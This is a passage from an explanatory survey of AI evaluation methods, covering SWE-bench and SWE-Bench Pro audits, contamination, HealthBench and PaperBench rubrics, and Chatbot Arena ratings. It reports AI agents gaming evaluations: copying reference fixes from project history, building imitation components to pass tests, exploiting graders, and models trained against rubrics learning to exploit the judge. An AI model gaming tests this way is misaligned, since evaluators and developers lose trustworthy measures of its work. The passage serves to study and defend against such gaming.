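With 16.4% of tasks flawed (f = 0.164), flawed tasks account for 33% of the failures of a model that solves 60% of the fair tasks, and 66% for a model that solves 90%. A model that solved every fair task would score 83.6% and fail the rest only because of flawed tests. The best score, 80.9%, was already close to that. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, which was probably true for comparing models that solved a third of the tasks.

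Tests that are too lenient are mostly found among the tasks that models pass. OpenAI's audit did not cover those tasks, so the 16.4% is an estimate of unfair failures only.

### How memory helps a model pass an unfair test

A model that has memorized the gold patch can pass even the unfair tests, so it can score above 83.6%. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and many developers train models on public code, so the training data can include test questions or answers. This is called *contamination*.

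GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. A programmer of equal skill who had never seen the fix would probably have chosen another name and failed.

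Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the top score had gained in six months. Memorization may not explain all of them, since a model can sometimes guess a name from the conventions of the surrounding code. But where it does, if two models fix the same bug equally well, the grader passes the one that reproduces the original developer's function name from its training data, so the grader's sensitivity varies with what each model was trained on.

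OpenAI also tested for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task, and up to 15 turns to get the same information from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A model judge rated how much each one revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django task and its exact patch when given only the task's identifier.

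OpenAI published examples from these tests but no overall rate, so they don't show how much of the benchmark any model had memorised. A model that can recite a patch when pressed may also not rely on it in an ordinary attempt. The Django reasoning is better evidence on that point, because the memorised material appeared while the model was working on the task. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same and use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

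### SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent both unfair tests and contamination. The benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of startups. The public projects have copyleft licences, which put legal conditions on reuse, so the developers expected companies to keep the code out of their training data. The tasks are also larger, with an average gold patch of 107 lines across four files.

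To reduce false rejections, people rewrote each issue and added a list of *requirements*, which describes the behaviour that the tests check, and, where necessary, an *interface*, which names the functions and classes that the tests use. One task adds Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements include the name of the new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and specify that the code should log a warning and skip the book if a search returns more than one result. Under SWE-bench's original rules, the agent would have had to guess the function's name, as in the pylint task.

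Without the requirements and interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions. That probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also tell an agent what to build, so the tasks may be harder without them. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that a correct solution can still fail the original tests, and that ideally a grader would accept any valid solution.

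When OpenAI probed SWE-Bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the starting point makes the rise look larger than it was. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, gives 23.3% as GPT-5's score at launch. In the paper, GPT-5 got that score at medium reasoning effort with a $2 cost limit. It scored 41.8% at high effort in the main results, which list no cost limit.

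### The second audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed every task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

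OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify. The first audit called these narrow.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer. The first audit described this as a problem of wide tests.
- *Misleading prompts* contradict the tests or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose prompt asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.
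- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.

The first three cause false rejections, and low coverage causes false acceptances. Renaming "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts" is reasonable, because a developer could repair a task like the sympy one either by adding the two missing issues to the prompt or by removing their tests.

The agents and the engineers disagreed most about low coverage. It was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review. Low coverage is harder to spot than an unfair rejection, which leaves a sensible patch and an error message as evidence. When a test checks too little, the run passes, and a reviewer has to compare the request with the tests to notice what is missing. Engineers also gave tasks several labels more often than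 the agents did. The two reviews' categories overlapped in 74% of cases. OpenAI concluded that the agent review was conservative, put the share of broken tasks at about 30%, and withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement.

Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they can't show how many broken tasks it missed. The filter is most likely to miss tasks with lenient tests.

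Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had estimated the grader's error rates another way. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random, collected patches from ten model configurations, and used a model to judge whether each patch solved its task. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.76, a specificity of 0.915 and a Youden's J of about 0.68. Datacurve reported that the corresponding error rates on DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. The company has an interest in the result, and its judge will have made mistakes too.

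If the 24% held for the whole benchmark, a flawless programmer would score about 76%, below the 80.3% the best model had reached. Thirty tasks are too few to conclude much from a 4-point gap. But it was also possible to pass these tasks without programming.

### Looking up the fix

The solution to every public task in SWE-Bench Pro is already online. An agent can find it if it has internet access or the project's full history on its machine. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

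When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, even though retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score. The model could apparently solve by itself roughly three quarters of the tasks where it had looked up the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar ratio in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. One frontier model passed 351 tasks by copying the reference solution, and it still passed 237 of them when the researchers blocked GitHub.

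A copied patch is correct and should pass the tests, but copying undermines task validity. It also distorts comparisons between models, because some look up solutions much more than others. In Cursor's runs, the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in the sealed environment, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points. GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

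In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because models had copied solutions from project histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The new benchmark also has different tasks, so copying may explain only part of the change.

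Agents can also interfere with the grading. If the grader runs the tests on the machine where the agent has been working, the agent can alter something the tests depend on without the change appearing in its patch. This isn't always a deliberate attack. Some agents that couldn't download a missing software component built an imitation that satisfied the tests on that machine. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, reports attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs.

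Benchmark developers have several defences, and most use more than one:

- They cut off the internet during the attempt and delete the part of the project's history that contains the fix.
- They apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there, so that nothing else the agent changed can affect the result.
- They restore the original test files before grading.
- They search transcripts for retrieved answers, and patches for imitations of missing components.
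- They have people try to cheat the tests before release.

Dan and colleagues checked whether grading in a fresh copy helps. Several runs with imitation components passed on the agent's own machine but failed in the fresh copy. An imitation inside the patch itself would still pass, so they also audit the patches. None of these measures addresses solutions that a model memorised in training.

### Repairing the benchmark

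Scale AI responded to the criticism in October 2026 with SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it made with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
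| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |

They changed or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. That figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because nearly half of those tasks needed only technical repairs, such as running the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite. The first three rows are closest to OpenAI's four kinds of flaw and add up to 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark.

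An AI agent first compared each task's instruction with its tests and gold patch, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged. In a separate check, four agent setups attempted every task, and a model judge decided whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The attempts exposed 39 suspect tasks that reading alone had missed. The limits of reading may also explain why so many flaws got past three reviewers per task in 2024, because it is hard to see that a test depends on one developer's choices until somebody writes a good solution that makes different ones.

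Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags. They rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. The most common rejected flag claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. For the remaining tasks, they required the instruction to state every behaviour that the hidden tests check, but not how the developer implemented it. They didn't edit tests to match an instruction, and normally dropped the task if the tests were at fault. One discarded task asked for a cache, a store of recent results, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed.

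A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The repair went into V2 only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Running the gold patch could not have replaced this step, because the tests were developed around that patch and it passes even those that are too narrow to accept other correct solutions. A known-good solution can reveal such a test only if its author worked independently.

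One repaired task concerns a tool that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". None of the agent setups passed the original version. After a sentence was added to the instruction, all five systems that tried the repaired version passed.

On V2, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, failing four of the 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Every task was solved by at least one system, so the tests do not make any task impossible.

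It is less clear how much skill a score of 99.4% represents. All the fixes were public before the developers trained these models, and Dan and colleagues list memorisation as a limitation. Some tests may also still be too lenient, because the agents' attempts could expose only tests that were too strict. Finding lenient tests depended on someone reading them and noticing a gap. Maintainers might also refuse to merge a patch that passes the tests. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades patches against maintainers' criteria, the best model scores 45.5%.

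DeepSWE avoids some of these problems by not using existing fixes. According to Epoch AI, its developers wrote 113 new tasks for open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects. They also wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does, regardless of how it is implemented. This takes far more work per task than collecting pull requests, which is presumably one reason the benchmark is so much smaller.

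Other developers have kept using both benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model from China, gives a SWE-Bench Pro score from August, after the retraction, though the model's developers first stopped agents from reading the answers in the project history. In October, *TestJack* (2026), a study of flaws in coding benchmarks, still called SWE-bench Verified the de facto standard.

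*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes what reviewers removed, any unstated test requirements, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI released all its reviewers' ratings in 2024 but hasn't published task-by-task labels for its 2026 audits. OpenAI's agent review of SWE-Bench Pro found 200 broken tasks, and Dan and colleagues' audits also flagged 200. Without the labels, outsiders can't tell how many tasks are in both sets.

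## Rubrics applied by a model: HealthBench and PaperBench

A grader can test a program by running it, but it can't test medical advice to a parent that way. An evaluator could ask a model judge whether the advice is good, but the answer would reveal little about what it was based on. A rubric replaces that question with narrower ones, such as whether the reply explains when to call a doctor or whether it suggests a dose that is unsafe for a baby. These are easier to answer, and a person can check each verdict separately.

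Rubrics still require judgement. People choose the criteria and how many points each is worth, and the judge decides whether a given sentence meets a criterion.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. The company worked with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, and each conversation has its own list, with a median of 11.

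A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points are for things a good answer should do, and negative points are for mistakes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. An answer earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety and 6 for addressing her fear, and loses 8 if it invents clinical information. The judge reads the conversation and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is

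score = points from all criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose the criteria are worth +7, +5, +3 and −8, and an answer meets all of them except the +5. Meeting the −8 criterion means making the mistake it describes. The answer earns 7 + 3 − 8 = 2 points out of 15, or 13%. Without the mistake, it would have scored 67%.

A score can also be negative. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a question from a clinician whose haemophilia patient is bleeding and losing blood pressure. The answer earns 7 points for recommending fluids but misses 8 because it doesn't give a specific dose of clotting factor. It also doesn't advise calling for emergency help, so it misses 10 points under one criterion and loses 10 under another. The total is −3 out of 25, or −12%. With that advice, the score would have been 68%. An omission this dangerous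 may deserve a penalty of 80 percentage points, but the penalty comes from two overlapping criteria, and its size isn't obvious from either one.

Published descriptions of HealthBench differ on how to treat negative scores. The pseudocode from Ravichandran and colleagues raises each answer's negative score to zero, while Inspect Evals raises only a negative final average. For two answers that score −12% and 50%, the first method gives an average of 25% and the second gives 19%. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. This suggests that OpenAI adjusts only the average, because under the first method a model would score 0.0% only if almost none of its answers had a positive score.

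This affects a comparison by Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for Synduct. They report that Synduct's medical assistant scored 68% on HealthBench Hard, compared with the 46% OpenAI published for GPT-5. If they scored the assistant as their pseudocode describes, part of its lead comes from how they calculated the score.

### Checking the judge against physicians

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared it with physicians, who made 60,896 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed this dataset in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. GPT-4.1's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always chose "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

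Physicians did not agree with each other much better than the judge agreed with them. Their macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's seven themes. They gave different verdicts in 22.5% of cases. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people who each marked 77% of criteria as met at random would differ only about 35% of the time.

Agreement figures can mislead in the other direction too. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench cases to Japanese practice. Its reviewers agreed on 93.7% of the criteria they checked, yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was close to zero because they approved nearly every criterion.

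The physician check also covers only 34 criteria, which describe important behaviours that physicians strongly agree on. It provides less evidence about the judge's accuracy on the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

Changing the judge can change the scores considerably. Inspect Evals reran the benchmark with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 16% to 22%, and o3 fell from 60% to about 51%, so the gap between them shrank from 44 points to 29. A judge with a lower Youden's J would narrow the gap in this way, though the o3 rerun used only 250 conversations. The maintainers kept GPT-4o-mini because two other small models did no better on the physician check, but that comparison didn't include GPT-4.1.

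### What a HealthBench score rewards

Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13% on HealthBench. When they were given answers from April 2025 models to improve, they scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and communication quality for 8%, so a short answer with the right decision can miss most of the available points, and the 13% score doesn't mean that doctors give good advice 13% of the time. This matters when interpreting claims like the one in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, which reports that GPT-5.5 Instant outscored physicians in all five categories of OpenAI's own evaluation.

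*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) found a similar pattern in Korean writing. AI essays received higher total scores on a 100-point rubric because they did better on formal features and organisation. Student essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, though the three readers agreed only weakly on those criteria.

*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's criteria and weights have no stated basis in medical evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, tested part of this objection on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor for clinicians' questions. A language model compared the 985 clinical criteria with published guidelines, and people checked some of its work. Guidelines supported 881 of the criteria (89%) and contradicted 28, so a model that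 follows the guidelines may lose points on a few criteria. For most of the rest, the guideline contained nothing relevant. The check didn't cover the weights, so that part of the objection remains unanswered.

The best HealthBench score OpenAI published in 2025 was 67.2%, for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, compared with 32.0% for GPT-4o. LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists Claude Fable 5 first among four models on HealthBench Professional, with 66.0%. LLM Reference, a similar site, treats scores adjusted for answer length as the standard for comparison, so adjusted scores shouldn't be compared with unadjusted ones.

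*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, departs further from HealthBench, which lets points for one criterion make up for failing another. It uses thresholds that require an answer to meet multiple criteria at once.

### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies rubrics to much larger tasks. An agent gets one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to reproduce its results by writing all the code from scratch, without seeing the original code or the rubric. CORE-Bench, by contrast, gives the agent working code.

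Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Below it are the individual contributions, which branch into smaller and smaller requirements. The lowest ones, called leaves, are specific enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves of three types:

- *Code development*: the code appears to implement a requirement correctly.
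- *Execution*: a particular step ran when the grader executed the agent's script on a fresh machine.
- *Result match*: the output reproduces a particular finding of the paper.

The judge passes or fails each leaf, and every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 2 and 1. The first has a code leaf and an execution leaf, each with a weight of 1, and a result leaf with a weight of 2. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets the wrong result scores 50% on this contribution. If it scores 100% on the second, its total is (2 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 3, or 67%.

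In a tree like PaperBench's, splitting a requirement into more leaves doesn't change its share of the score. In a flat list like HealthBench's, a topic with ten criteria usually gets a larger share of the points than it would with two.

Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality.

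An expert took tens of hours to grade one submission by hand. The model judge grades each leaf of the rubric separately, using the paper, the full rubric and the ten files it ranks as most relevant. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues compared several models' grades with human grades on partial replications of five papers.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
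| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge, which misgrades about one in six leaves, the individual requirements in a rubric. At $100 an hour, 30 hours of expert grading would cost $3,000, about 45 times as much as using o3-mini. Each paper has over 400 leaves on average, so random errors largely cancel out in the total score, but a consistent bias does not.

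The judge's error rate must also depend on the submission. If the judge passed 17% of unmet requirements in every submission, a worthless one would score around 17%, yet the weakest agent in the main experiment averaged 2.6%. The judge is probably much more accurate when an agent has done almost nothing, and a submission without the required script automatically fails every execution and result leaf. An error rate measured on five papers therefore can't be applied directly to correct every agent's score.

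The best agent in that experiment, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, against 13.2% for o1. With a different scaffold that stopped agents from finishing early, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. These results date from April 2025, and today's agents are far more capable.

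A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code leaves and doesn't run anything. Its scores measure whether code looks right to a judge, which is weaker than showing that the code reproduces a paper. Grading costs about $10 per submission, but o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) later used part of this variant to test a new method, partly because the full benchmark is expensive.

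### Vague, overlapping and missing criteria

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) gives its experts several rules for writing criteria. An answer that satisfies the whole rubric should be a good answer. No fact should appear in two criteria, because an answer would then lose points twice for one error, as in the haemophilia example. Experts should also split any criterion that joins several conditions with "and".

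There is good evidence for splitting criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a model judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some. For example, a judge might accept "recommends rest and fluids" for an answer that mentions only rest. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting an answer on the right topic that never made the required claim. Splitting criteria addresses the first problem, and more specific wording might reduce the other two.

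Anthropic warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgements. The HealthBench data supports this only weakly. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with evaluative wording, but differences in the text explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

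Adding the missing details to the conversations might therefore reduce disagreement more than rewording the criteria. But HealthBench leaves some details out on purpose to test whether a model asks for them, so adding them all would remove part of the test. Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

Missing criteria are harder to notice than vague ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of an answer with a factual error that doesn't lower its score because no criterion covers it. This risk is greater when a model writes the rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment on JudgeBench, a test of model judges, in which GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written from a simple prompt. A poor rubric can be worse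 than none, probably because the judge then focuses on the wrong things.

*RubricRAG* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human ones by measuring the share of human criteria that the model missed, the share of the model's criteria that match no human criterion, and how many of the model's criteria duplicate each other. The second measure has the same weakness as grading against an incomplete reference answer, because it treats a good criterion as invented if the experts overlooked it.

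*Rubricon* (2026) tries to find and fix weaknesses in model-written rubrics. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates answers by strong and weak models. A model then writes answers designed to satisfy that rubric, and any defects in those answers become new criteria. The method also removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can meet. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the initial selection could also favour habits of strong models that are unrelated to quality, such as writing longer answers.

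### One criterion at a time, yes or no, or "unknown"

HealthBench and PaperBench both use a separate judge call for each criterion, as Anthropic recommends. A separate call prevents the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but the judge has to reread everything each time. For PaperBench, that adds up to about 50 million tokens per submission.

It is less clear how much separate calls for each criterion improve accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues put all the criteria for an answer into one call, and their better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still agreed with the majority of the three stronger models on about 92% of criteria. But those three models also judged all the criteria in one call, so they could share any errors that this causes. A fair test would be to judge the same answers both ways and compare the results with human labels. Until a developer has done that for their own rubric,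 separate calls are the safer choice when the criteria are few and the answers are short.

Some evidence favors yes-or-no criteria over scales. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed answers in ways that should not affect the grade, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing. Four judges graded more consistently on two benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts than on student essays scored from 1 to 6. But the tests used only about ten samples each, and exact matches are harder to achieve on a six-point scale. On a related test of essay scoring, the judges' average errors were only 0.23 to 0.48 points.

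Neither HealthBench nor PaperBench lets the judge answer "unknown". The option would be most useful in PaperBench, where the code that meets a requirement could be in a file outside the ten that the judge sees, so a verdict of "not met" would be a guess. It would help less with the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because "not met" is the correct verdict when an answer leaves out a required statement.

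An "unknown" also needs a scoring rule. If an answer meets six of ten equally weighted criteria, fails two and gets "unknown" on two, it scores 60% when unknowns count as failures and 75% when the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out could reward answers that are hard to check, so having a person grade the unknowns is better where the budget allows.

### Training a model against a rubric

Developers also use rubrics for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Small flaws in a grader then matter much more, because the model can learn to exploit them.

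Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, and used three stronger models to check its progress. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the scores given by the stronger models levelled off. Among medical criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The better judge reduced the problem considerably, but it costs more to run.

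The rubric still had flaws when a better judge applied it. When the three stronger models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the better judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubric's weight was for including things, with only 9% for being correct or avoiding things.

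*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up points. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the 34 criteria that physicians agreed were important fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the advice to see a doctor.

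The study also edited answers from the untrained model to see what the reward encouraged. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

With a simple sum, a criterion is worth the same number of points however hard it is to meet. Suppose a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink water are worth one point each, and the model gets the decision right 20% of the time but never gives the reminder. Learning to always give the reminder adds one point. If the two criteria instead form a group that earns two points only when both are met, the same change adds an average of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points. After that, learning to always make the right decision adds an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points, twice as much as under the sum.

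| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria or giving one overall score helped, while shortening the answers barely did. So adjusting scores for length, as HealthBench Professional does, may penalise long answers without removing the incentive to write them. The overall score did as well as the study's own method, the rewritten groups, which is evidence against the idea that judging criteria separately is always better. Separate verdicts can be more useful for finding what is wrong with an answer, even if their sum is a poor target for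 training.

None of the changes brought the model back to 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. Using the same criteria in a different way recovered at most about 40% of the loss, so the lack of penalties for important faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues propose as an explanation, could still account for some of the rest. The effect also varied by subject. With summed criteria, the equivalent score fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the study doesn't establish.

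Other researchers have tried related remedies. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score fall during training while the total rises. They compare answers on each part separately so that no part dominates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training. It also uses a stronger judge from a different model family to regrade the model's answers every 20 steps, on questions unlike those used for training. A developer can use that check with any training method. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

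## Comparing answers for helpfulness: Chatbot Arena and model judges of preference

A rubric works when people can list in advance what a good answer should contain. That is often hard to do for *helpfulness*, which is how well an answer serves what the user needed. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I get out of my lease?" The best answer depends on facts the question leaves out, such as the country and whether the tenant wants a cheaper flat or is afraid of a housemate. A law student may want the statute, while a first-time tenant needs to know whom to write to and by when. An accurate summary of the lease could be useless to both. A grader who reads only the question and the answer also never learns the outcome, such as whether the landlord returns the deposit weeks later.

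Asking people to score answers out of ten doesn't solve this, because each person applies their own standard and that standard changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this change on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. A visitor can pick a winner, call a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The study covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models that did not change during that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Individual voters also became harsher, so the rise can't be due only to a change in who was voting. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat through 2024.

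This is good evidence for asking which answer is better instead of how good each one is. The comparison loses information, though, because a tenant who gets two wrong answers can still prefer one of them. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). An evaluator who needs absolute verdicts can keep some unchanged models in the test and subtract the drift in those models' scores. In this data, that cut the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

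### Turning votes into ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. Visitors write their own prompts, choose between two models' answers, and learn the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they chose pairwise votes because it is hard to set a consistent grading standard across so many people.

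A plain win rate would be unfair to models that face strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating R. On the leaderboard's scale, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78 to 1, and 400 × log₁₀(1.78) is 100, so A's rating should be 100 points above B's. If B also wins 64 of 100 votes against C, the formula predicts that A beats C with odds of 1.78 × 1.78, or 3.16 to 1, which is 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Real votes don't fit the formula exactly, so a program computes the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable.

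The top models' scores are now very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly round-up, lists Claude Fable 5 first in early September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4. With a 2-point lead, the first would beat the second in 50.3% of votes. Kimi K3 Max, in twelfth place, had 1489 points, so the leader would beat it in only about 53% of votes.

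One number per model also hides differences between tasks. Chiang and colleagues used a model judge to compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. Those results correspond to rating gaps of almost 590 points and 23 points, so the overall gap depends heavily on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those of a company's customers.

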